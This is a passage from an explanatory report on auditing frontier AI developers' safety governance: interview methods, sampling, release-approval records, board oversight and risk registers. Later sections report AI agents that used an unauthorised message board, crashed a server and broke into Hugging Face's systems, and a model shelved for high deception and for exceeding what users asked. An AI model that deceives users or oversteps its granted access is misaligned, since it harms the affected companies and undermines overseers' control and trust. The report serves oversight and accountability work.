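These rules are the audit criteria, the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against. The auditor and the company should agree in advance on what the rules mean, including whether an approval later the same day counts as "beforehand". The plan also sets the scope, dates and methods, and ISO advises keeping it flexible enough to change as the auditor learns more.

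The auditor then requests documents, and should ask for whole categories, such as every exemption ticket since January, because a company that chooses the examples will choose favorable ones. The auditor should also ask for earlier versions of the policy and for the system log that records when engineers actually changed the filter. ISO suggests checking whether documents are complete, correct, consistent with each other and up to date.

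A document can pass all four checks and still mislead, because someone may have written it after the date it bears. An approval dated 3 March needs explaining if its file was created on 20 May, though the reason may be innocent, such as a move to new software. Version histories and emails with the file attached can help to date it, but Larkfield's own administrators control most of those systems, so a determined forger could alter these records too.

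Missing records are probably a more common problem than forged ones. People make decisions by phone or in a chat that deletes itself after a week, then write only "approved as discussed" in the ticket. The auditor can't recover the conversation, but can start an interview by asking what was discussed. Auditors can also make the problem worse. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels if they expect a reviewer to read their messages.

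### Whom to interview, and how

The European Court of Auditors' *Audit Interview* recommends choosing interviewees who cover the relevant areas and ranks before drafting detailed questions. At Larkfield, the auditor would want to interview the account manager who passed on the customer's request, the engineer who changed the filter, the head of safeguards and the executive above her. Speaking to a tester whom nobody consulted would also help. Executives can explain what the company intended, but the engineer is more likely to know what happens in practice when a large customer complains.

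Under ISO's guidance, the company appoints guides who help the auditor identify people to interview and arrange meetings. A guide may suggest people who are good at talking to auditors, so it is safer to take names from the tickets and the system log.

ISACA's *The Interview as an Audit Tool During an IT Audit* advises auditors to send the topics in advance but never the specific questions, even if the company asks for them. A company that has the questions may send written answers and skip the interview. At Larkfield, the legal department might well review those answers before the auditors see them.

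The wording of a question also affects the answer. Internal Auditor's *Plan for Effective Interviews* recommends mixing open questions, which let people volunteer things the auditor didn't know to ask about, with closed ones that confirm particular facts. It warns against leading questions, which reveal the answer the auditor expects. "The head of safeguards always approves these first, doesn't she?" will usually get a yes. "Tell me about the last time a customer wanted the filter off" is much better, and it is also better than asking how exemptions normally work, which people tend to answer by reciting the policy.

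The auditor should hear this account before showing the engineer any documents. If the engineer first sees a ticket with an approval at 10:14, he will probably fit his memory to it, perhaps without noticing. After he has given his account, the auditor can show him the ticket and ask about any differences. ISO also recommends going through a summary of the interview with the person interviewed, so that he can correct misunderstandings.

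No manager or company lawyer should be in the room during an interview. An engineer is unlikely to say that his manager told him to skip the approval if she is sitting next to him, and the lawyer represents the company, not the engineer. ISO lets the audit team leader exclude observers who might interfere, but it also allows a guide to witness the audit for the company where appropriate. An auditor should therefore get private interviews written into the contract. Larkfield's lawyers are right to worry about trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, but they can address this by briefing staff beforehand on what they may discuss.

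Interviewees also need a promise of confidentiality. ISO's guidance forbids auditors to share information with outsiders without the client's approval, which protects Larkfield, but it doesn't clearly prevent the auditor from telling Larkfield who said what. The auditor has to promise interviewees separately not to do that, and be honest about the limits of the promise. If only two people ran a test, any remark about it points to one of them, and a court might order the auditor to hand over the notes.

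Confidential remarks are hard to use as evidence, since under ISO's guidance auditors should rely only on information they can verify to some degree. They are most useful as leads. If someone says privately that engineers switched the filter off for a bank in June, the auditor can check the June log and cite it.

### Comparing accounts of one event

The best protection against rehearsed answers is to ask several people separately about the same event, preferably on the same day. Small disagreements between their accounts are normal, but if four people use the same unusual phrase, they have probably been talking to each other.

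Suppose the account manager says that the head of safeguards approved an exemption by phone on Tuesday, but the head of safeguards remembers first hearing of it on Thursday. The log shows that the engineer switched the filter off on Wednesday. The auditor may never find out whose memory is right, but can report a finding either way, because Larkfield's policy required written approval beforehand and there was none.

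A spoken assurance can decide whether a safety review happens. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth at the time, she said no. This is one witness's account, given in a lawsuit over other matters. An auditor who heard it would need to ask Altman and the lawyers separately and look for any written legal advice. Murati also testified under threat of perjury, whereas a private auditor cannot put an interviewee under oath.

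Interviewing staff separately works less well when they all have the same reason to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. They think this finding matters if staff gain collectively from a release or a rising valuation. At a company where most employees own shares, this shared incentive could apply to nearly everyone the auditor wants to interview.

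### Watching the process and repeating a check

For a walkthrough, the auditor would choose one exemption and follow it from the customer's first email to the day the filter came back on. Each person involved would show on their own screen what they did. The auditor might notice that the engineer can change the filter without entering a ticket number. That is a weakness in the control's design even if nobody has exploited it, and few people would think to mention it in an interview.

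Gomez and colleagues regard this kind of operational evidence as essential, because without it an auditor can confirm only that sensible policies exist. They give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers used those vulnerabilities in the company's huge 2017 data breach. Still, one walkthrough shows only that the process worked or failed once, and the result tells an auditor little if Larkfield chose the case or had a month to prepare it.

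The auditor can also observe the weekly meeting where staff discuss exemptions, and see who speaks and whether anyone ever says no. The real decision may have been made before the meeting, and people tend to behave better when someone is watching. But that tendency can also make any carelessness the auditor sees stronger evidence. If the group approves fourteen exemptions in six minutes with an auditor in the room, it probably isn't more careful on other days.

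Finally, the auditor can repeat a check, which is called re-performance. At Larkfield, the auditor could send test questions through the accounts of twenty customers who have no exemption, to see whether the filter blocks them. The auditor could also give the papers for an old exemption to an independent biologist and ask whether she would have approved it. Of the auditor's methods, re-performance relies least on what people tell the auditor. However, the first test shows only how the filter works today, and it requires access that developers may refuse. The biologist might also disagree with Larkfield only because reasonable experts differ.

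### How many cases are enough

None of these methods shows how often staff break a rule. To estimate that, the auditor needs a sample, and it has to be larger than people expect.

Suppose Larkfield granted 400 exemptions last year, and the auditor wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them broke the approval rule. If exactly 5% did, the probability that *n* randomly chosen cases all followed the rule would be 0.95 to the power *n*. The auditor needs a sample large enough to bring this probability below 0.05. It is 0.051 for 58 cases and 0.0485 for 59, so the auditor needs 59 random cases with no violations. To allow for one violation, the auditor would have to plan for 93 cases.

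The same calculation gives the highest rate of rule-breaking that a clean sample leaves open:

| Random cases tested, all clean | Upper bound on the rate of rule-breaking, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Model releases are too rare for sampling. If Larkfield makes twelve releases a year, one bad release is more than 8% of the total. An auditor who tested eleven would have a one-in-twelve chance of missing the bad one, which is more than the 5% risk of error allowed, so the auditor has to test all twelve.

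If all twelve cases are clean and the records are accurate, Larkfield followed the rule last year. This is much weaker evidence that it will follow the rule next year. If the twelve cases are treated as a sample of a continuing process, the upper bound on the rate of violations is about 22%, because a process that broke the rule that often would still produce a clean year about one time in twenty. At twelve releases a year, collecting 59 cases would take almost five years. By then Larkfield would have changed its staff, its models and probably the rule itself, so the cases would no longer come from one process.

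Even these figures are optimistic. They are correct only if the auditor recognises every breach, and a backdated approval would count as a clean case. The list of cases must also be complete. If engineers switched the filter off for ten customers without opening a ticket, no sample of tickets will include those ten, so the auditor should draw the sample from the system log. Releases are also not independent, since the same few people may approve all of them under the same pressure.

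ISO also accepts judgement-based sampling, in which experienced auditors choose the cases. Nobody can calculate how uncertain the result is, but this method may still be the better way to find serious problems. An auditor looking for a dangerous exemption would do well to start with those Larkfield granted in the week before it signed a large contract. It makes sense to take both kinds of sample and report them separately, because a failure rate among suspicious cases would make the whole process look worse than it is.

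### Written findings and the company's response

As in certification, each finding should name the requirement and the evidence. Larkfield can confirm or dispute a finding that "in four of 59 cases, engineers switched off the filter before the head of safeguards approved it", whereas "exemption controls need strengthening" is nearly useless. ISO wants auditors to check the evidence for each finding with the company and record any unresolved disagreement in the report. The report should also warn that the sample may not be representative. Auditors should raise urgent problems before the report is ready. For example, if the auditor discovers that the filter is off for everyone, Larkfield needs to know that afternoon.

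The company then replies in writing. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer's incident logs don't keep enough of a conversation to investigate what went wrong, because routine deletion has already removed key data. The auditor rates this as a medium risk and recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management's response sets a deadline and names an owner, but it is only a promise, so someone has to return and verify that the company made the change and that it worked. In this example, the auditor could pick a flagged session from two months earlier and ask to see it.

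### A year inside AstraZeneca

For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit of its AI governance. They did not carry out the audit themselves. Ethics-based audits assess whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with ethical principles.

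Earlier writing on such audits had concentrated on metrics and ways of displaying results. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were common ones in governing any large company. It had to apply the same standards across a decentralised organisation, decide what the audit would cover, and get staff to understand and adopt the changes. Measuring actual outcomes was also hard.

The study shows that outsiders can get a detailed picture of how a large company governs its AI if the company is willing and they have plenty of time. Twelve months is far longer than the few weeks or months that Brundage and colleagues expect a basic frontier audit to take. The study does not establish that the audit made AstraZeneca's AI safer or more ethical, and a drug company that uses AI faces different dangers from a company that trains frontier models. Scope would be at least as hard to settle at Larkfield, where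 managers might disagree about whether the audit covers an experimental agent that only six engineers use.

### The review of OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, and four days later the company decided to rehire him. In December, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. According to OpenAI, the firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Few governance auditors will have this much material about one decision.

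OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The special committee then expressed full confidence in him.

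This settled who would run the company and gave a clear account of how the directors had carried out the dismissal, but not of why they had stopped trusting Altman. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). The summary leaves out whether WilmerHale found any of these. Without the underlying facts or the standard WilmerHale applied, outsiders cannot judge whether "did not mandate removal" was a generous or harsh verdict.

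WilmerHale concluded that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This finding describes the directors' motives, and the summary contains no opinion on whether OpenAI's safety process worked.

Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that the investigation had never produced a written report. WilmerHale briefed the special committee, but accounts differ on who else heard the findings. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, and an unnamed person denied it. Both statements come from a New Yorker passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. A written report with a dated distribution list would have settled the question. Without one, an auditor who wanted to know what happened in November 2023 might have to interview everyone again, years later and after a lawsuit in which several of them had taken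 sides.

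## Auditing release approvals and board oversight

A release decision should be easier to reconstruct than the dismissal of a chief executive, because staff know in advance that they will have to make it, the company has usually specified who takes part, and test servers and deployment tools record much of it automatically. The auditor wants to know whether the approval process could have stopped the model's release, or whether people filled in the forms after deciding to launch.

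### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) describes the company's procedure in unusual detail. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and safeguards for each release the framework covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A launch could therefore comply with the framework even if the group gave no advice, and an auditor should count how many launches went ahead that way.

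OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the framework, the committee can also review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, points out that the committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit, while a separate corporation builds the models. The framework predates this split, so an auditor would also need OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which let the committee halt a release.

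Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors could object but did not vote. Version 3.0 then reorganized the policy around Risk Reports. The officer still runs the process, the board approves changes to the policy, and the trust can request an outside review. An auditor would have to find out which of the earlier steps Anthropic still follows before a launch.

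At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before a model with a listed dangerous capability goes on general release. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework lists three councils as examples of such a body, joined by "and/or", so an auditor would first have to find out which of them reviewed the safety case. At NVIDIA, the approver depends on the model's risk class, so whoever sets the class partly determines who approves the model. An auditor should therefore check that the class is correct before checking the approval.

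### Rebuilding one release file

Larkfield's auditor works backwards from the model that customers are using. Engineers can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number, and the auditor compares it with the fingerprint in the test records. The filter, the model's tools and Larkfield's standing instructions also count as part of the final version, because the same weights may be safe behind one filter and dangerous behind another.

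The auditor then puts every dated event in order:

| Time as recorded | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 10:00 | Testers fix the test plan and the biology threshold | Test server |
| 6 May, 18:40 | Engineers freeze the final version | Build log |
| 11 May, 09:15 | The biology test starts on that version | Test server |
| 12 May, 14:30 | A tester objects that the test understates the model's ability | Approval system |
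| 13 May, 11:00 | The chief executive lets the team postpone a test in other languages | Approval system |
| 14 May, 09:20 | The final biology result comes in just under the threshold | Test server |
| 14 May, 14:00 | The advisory group recommends release | Approval system |
| 14 May, 15:30 | An executive approves it, if six account reviewers are in place by launch | Approval system |
| 18 May, 08:00 | Six reviewers start work | Staff logins |
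| 18 May, 09:00 | The model goes on sale | Deployment log |

This file looks good. The testers wrote their plan before they saw any results, and the fingerprints match. The papers the executive opened include the tester's objection. Larkfield's policy allows only the chief executive to postpone a test, and the chief executive signed. The auditor confirmed from login records that the reviewers were at work an hour before launch, since a rota shows only who was scheduled.

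But the test server runs on California time, and the approval system uses universal time, which is seven hours ahead in May. The biology result therefore arrived at 16:20 universal time, 50 minutes after the executive approved the release and more than two hours after the advisory group recommended it.

No one necessarily lied. The executive may have seen a draft score, or a tester may have told her by phone that it looked fine. The final score was under the threshold, so the launch would probably have gone ahead anyway. But if the score had been above it, Larkfield would already have approved the model, and someone would have had to notice and withdraw the approval four days before a launch that customers were expecting. The auditor should ask the executive what information she had at 15:30 and check earlier releases for the same problem.

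The auditor should also get records of every run from the test server, including abandoned ones. If the testers ran the biology test five times and filed only the last result, the dates would still be in order.

Later events can also undermine an approval. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. An auditor could check whether any of those conditions has occurred since launch and whether anyone at OpenAI was watching for them.

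### Approvals before release

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, so an approval check just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Auditors also need to examine who approves training runs, tests and internal use.

OpenAI's decisions that summer show what this would involve. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had paused two weeks of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest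 level, which no OpenAI model had reached before.

OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for not doing so. A compliance reviewer could hardly call this a breach, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, not made a promise. An auditor could still ask who approved the restart on 28 August and which written standard for safeguards that person applied. The pause would be easy to verify, since the computing cluster's records show when the chips were in use.

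OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now, but even modest documentation would give auditors a written record of decisions that might otherwise leave only a few chat messages.

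Internal use of models needs its own check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. An auditor could test this by picking twenty internal sessions involving tools at random from the server logs and asking for the monitoring record of each.

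### The joint safety board and GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI once ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models and features before release. In *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that OpenAI's directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a meeting.

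To settle what happened, an auditor would want the joint board's minutes, a dated approval for each feature and any notes of what Altman told the directors. There may be an innocent explanation. People can leave a meeting believing they have permission when the others think they only discussed the idea, or they may treat approval of one feature as approval of the whole package. This is a good reason to keep a separate sign-off record for every feature, naming the version it covers. An auditor should make the same kind of check on Mira Murati's testimony about a model that supposedly had legal clearance to skip a safety board.

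### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back.

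This is better evidence that the approval process works than any policy document, because OpenAI gave up a product it had intended to sell. But OpenAI also had business reasons to hesitate. Its models had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, and Not For Private Gain notes that it was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Another embarrassing incident could have seriously damaged its business. A purely commercial company might have made the same decision and given the same public explanation.

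An auditor would first ask what "the bar" was and when it was written down. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not deception. The Frontier Governance Framework has loss-of-control tiers that cover a model's ability to deceive, but OpenAI describes most of that scale as exploratory. If staff had set a maximum rate of deceptive behaviour in July and the model exceeded it in September, the release gate worked as intended. If executives instead acted on unease about the results, they may still have decided well, but nobody can rely on them to react the same way next time.

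The auditor would also want the advisory group's recommendation, the name of the person who decided, and the sales forecast for October. The commercial explanation would be less plausible if OpenAI had forecast large revenues and customers were already waiting, and more plausible if there were a note that the model was too expensive to run or barely better than its predecessor. The auditor should also compare GPT-6.1 Astra with models that OpenAI did release, since the company might have approved an earlier model with similar results and better sales prospects, and check whether OpenAI's engineers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company shelved it.

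### How to audit a board

Minutes alone may not show how carefully a board considered a release. Lawyers often draft them to be short, and "the directors discussed the release" could describe an hour of argument or a quick approval. The papers given to the directors are more useful, because an auditor can compare them with what the testers wrote. The auditor can also check when the directors received them, since the software boards use to share papers normally records this.

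The auditor can work out from the agenda and the calendar how long the board spent discussing a release. If Larkfield's directors spent only eleven minutes on the new model, they probably relied entirely on the executive's summary. But time is only a rough guide, because a committee may have reviewed the model beforehand.

The questions directors asked about a release are good evidence of how well they oversaw it. The auditor should list every question, find the answers and see what changed as a result. Asking whether the test covered other languages is meaningful oversight if it leads to another week of testing, but it counts for little if the director gets a vague answer and drops the matter.

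The power to stop a release should be set out in a legal document, such as a board resolution, and the auditor should read that document. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution that defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority. OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders don't know which decisions the committee has the right to approve.

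Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, though an auditor would want to know which models these were, how long each delay lasted, and whether OpenAI did further work on them in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays only when they would cause OpenAI little inconvenience.

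The auditor should also check how quickly bad news reaches the directors. Not For Private Gain has assembled a chronology of the events before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board on 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The public does not know when the committee first heard about these events. An auditor would look for the earliest committee paper that mentions the agents' behaviour and compare its date with the chronology. If the directors first heard in late July, they had no chance to question the 7 July decision to resume the evaluations.

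### The argument for internal audit

Outside audits are periodic, but directors need reliable information all year. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that a permanent internal audit unit could supply it. The unit could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Because it reports to the board, an executive who wants to launch can't edit its findings before directors see them. Gomez and colleagues cite problems that Schuett also identified, including conflicts with release schedules, the need for rare technical skills, and the difficulty of staying independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

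Gomez and colleagues examine the choices a developer would face in setting up such a unit. The unit could audit models, the technical systems around them, or governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest, but they can miss what is happening in the technical systems. Combining the types covers these gaps but costs more.

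The next choice is whether the company's own staff or an outside firm should do the audit work. Staff can see secret material without it leaving the company, but those who move over from a safety team may end up auditing controls they designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to more secrets than a developer may want to share. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists when needed. The arrangement can change over time. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

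Deciding how often to audit is harder. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days. They consider annual audits adequate for governance because decision-making structures change slowly, and suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an unexpected event, such as a release without the required approval.

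Events in 2026 cast doubt on that last assumption. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in six months. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this. Establishing whether the people who assess catastrophic risk still work as a team should not depend on press reports. An internal auditor could do it in an afternoon by comparing organisation charts and checking who wrote the latest reports to the advisory group.

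Developers also have to decide how much internal auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: policies and organisation charts, internal reports and control designs, interviews and incident records, and logs and code. An auditor who saw only the policies and charts could confirm that Larkfield has a release gate, but would need the logs and code to find the error in its clocks.

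### Responsibility under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it a reason to answer these questions. Under Commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing whether it manages systemic risk adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. "Systemic risk" is the Code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The signatory can assign the assessment to an internal unit, an outside firm or both.

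OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code and has that company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but it leaves an auditor with questions. It mentions legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit unit. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves a release. Under that framework, the chief executive decides and OpenAI Ireland's directors have no role.

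An auditor would therefore have to find out whether the Irish directors see the test results before a European launch, and whether they could delay it after the chief executive in San Francisco had approved it. Internal documents may give them these powers. If they receive only a report after the launch, the company has given responsibility to people who can't exercise it.

### Do directors know enough to help?

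Critics doubt that directors can oversee frontier AI. Most directors can't evaluate a test for biological weapons risk or an experiment on AI deception, so they rely on the people they are supposed to question. They may also have conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain found that every member of OpenAI's nonprofit board except Kolter also sat on the board of the corporation it oversees. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Safety and Security Committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

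The GPT-4 case shows that a board member can check some aspects of release approvals without technical expertise. Toner asked for the approvals of the three enhancements and counted them, which didn't require understanding how the enhancements worked. Many of the most useful questions are similar, such as when the result arrived, who disagreed and what happened to last year's conditions. For questions that do require expertise, a committee can hire its own experts if it has a budget that management can't cut. An auditor can check whether the committee has ever hired any.

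Independence is harder to fix, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The restructuring agreements give OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit board, but it had not named one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. One more such director would help a little, but giving the committee a few full-time staff who report only to it would probably help more, since even an independent director won't read test logs while holding another job.

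Critics are right that a board can't serve as the main technical check, but it can insist that the check happens and refuse to proceed without it. Doing so takes persistence more than technical expertise.

### Finding out whether gates bind

A release gate constrains a company if it sometimes stops or changes a release the company wanted to make. The number of refusals is a poor measure of this. Staff who know a gate is strict won't submit a bad model, so a strict gate and a useless one may both have no refusals.

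The auditor should list every model that staff prepared for release, including those they withdrew or tested again, and compare the first version submitted with the one that went on sale. If the advisory group's comments regularly led to stronger filters or later launch dates, the approval process has some effect even if nobody ever recorded a rejection.

Auditors can learn the most from decisions where safety and revenue conflicted. If Larkfield delays minor models for weak test results but approves its flagship with the same results, its approval process fails to constrain the releases that matter most. Results that repeatedly land just under the threshold are also suspicious. Five models in a row that score 18 or 19 against a limit of 20 might reflect careful engineering, or testers who stopped looking for problems once they had a passing score.

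Because each company makes few major releases, auditors could learn more by recording the same facts at every developer: the test threshold and when it was set, the test result, the advisory group's recommendation, the final decision, the planned and actual launch dates, and the revenue expected at the time. After several dozen releases, they could see whether companies delay launches after bad test results, and whether they stop doing so when enough revenue is at stake.

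## Auditing whether a risk register covers catastrophic and new risks

A release gate can only stop a danger that somebody has thought of. Larkfield's executive could weigh the biology result because the company had listed biological weapons as a risk and written a test for them. If nobody thinks of a danger, the company will have no test or threshold for it and nothing to sign, but the release file will still look complete. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment, but companies largely decide for themselves which risks go into it. An auditor therefore has to check the entries in the risk register and look for missing ones.

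### What a usable entry contains

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest that each entry in the register should name an owner, give the level of risk before and after safeguards, and include a plan with deadlines and resources. They also want the company to measure danger with key risk indicators, such as test scores, and to measure how well safeguards work with key control indicators. The company decides in advance what level the control indicators must reach if the risk indicators pass a certain threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that a register should record how the company looked for risks and what it assumed, and should keep earlier versions.

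Larkfield's entry for biological weapons might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A small group with little training uses the model to fix failed laboratory work, makes a biological weapon and kills thousands of people |
| Cause | The model is good at explaining why a procedure failed, and a patient user may get past the filter |
| Owner | Head of safeguards, who can restrict or withdraw the model |
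| Likelihood without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 a year |
| Likelihood with safeguards | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500 a year |
| Highest likelihood the board accepts | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Controls | Biology filter; account-review team |
| Warning indicators | Biology test score (now 19, limit 20); share of test attacks the filter blocks (now 99.4%, minimum 99%); outside reports of criminals using AI for laboratory work |
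| If the score passes 20 | No release until the filter blocks 99.9% |
| Action plan | An outside laboratory repeats the biology test by 30 June |
| Basis | Six biologists' estimates from March, which assume that nobody steals the model weights |
| Status | Open; next review 1 July |

This entry gives an auditor specific points to follow up. The estimates assume that nobody steals the weights, so theft needs its own entry. The likelihood with safeguards could be as high as 1 in 500, twice what the board accepts, so the owner should explain why the model is on sale. An entry that read "AI misuse: high" would give the auditor nothing to check, because nobody could tell from it which safeguard addressed the risk or what would make the risk worse.

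### Scores for rare events

Many companies would replace Larkfield's ranges with a heat map, a grid that rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and colours each combination from green to red. The EU Code of Practice allows such scores and grids, as well as probability distributions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

The arithmetic can also be misleading. Suppose each step on both scales is a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 1 means once in 10,000 years and a 5 means every year, while a severity of 1 means one death and a 5 means 10,000 deaths. Three very different risks then cause an average of one death a year:

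| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths, once in 10,000 years | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 deaths, once in 100 years | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| One death every year | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the company multiplies the two ratings, the middle risk scores almost twice as high as the catastrophe. Most people would probably worry more about the catastrophe, since society can't recover from it as easily. Nobody has the data to tell whether the catastrophe would happen once in 10,000 years or once in 1,000, yet choosing the higher frequency would double its score.

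Defenders of estimates reply that a company makes this judgement even if it doesn't write it down. Larkfield has to decide how much to spend on its filter, which implies a view of how much risk is tolerable. Campos and colleagues would let companies describe a harm in words and put a number only on its likelihood, for example no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts can then break the scenario into steps and estimate the likelihood of each one.

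This makes the estimate easier to challenge, because a biologist who thinks the figure for one step is far too low can say so. The estimate is still imprecise. If a scenario has three steps and the figure for each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low. The reply is therefore a good defence of giving ranges with reasons, but not of giving a single score. An auditor who finds only a coloured square should ask for the range behind it.

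### Looking for missing risks

Published safety frameworks give an auditor little information for judging what a risk register covers. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies they assessed monitor only two to four kinds of risk. All twelve scored 10% or less for having a process to find new kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

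The easiest check is to compare the register with outside lists. The EU Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code must also consider other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, as ALLAI (2025) explains. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 classifications of AI risk and report that one, the MIT AI Risk Repository, contains more than 1,700 risks.

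Nobody could manage 1,700 risks properly, so Larkfield has to leave most of them out, and the auditor should ask why it excluded the ones it did. Campos and colleagues would allow a company to exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. This would be a large change for Cohere, whose framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models replicating themselves, partly because research on them is immature. Cohere deserves credit for giving a reason, but when research is immature, nobody knows whether the risk is small.

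Comparing lists also works badly if the auditor only ticks off categories. "Cyberattack" might mean that a criminal uses Larkfield's model or that Larkfield's own agent attacks a stranger, and these need different safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks focus more on what models can do than on the tools and access that companies give those models. They also relay a warning that a long list can seem complete when it isn't. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a useful habit of keeping a visible empty slot for any way a harm could happen that they have not yet learned to test.

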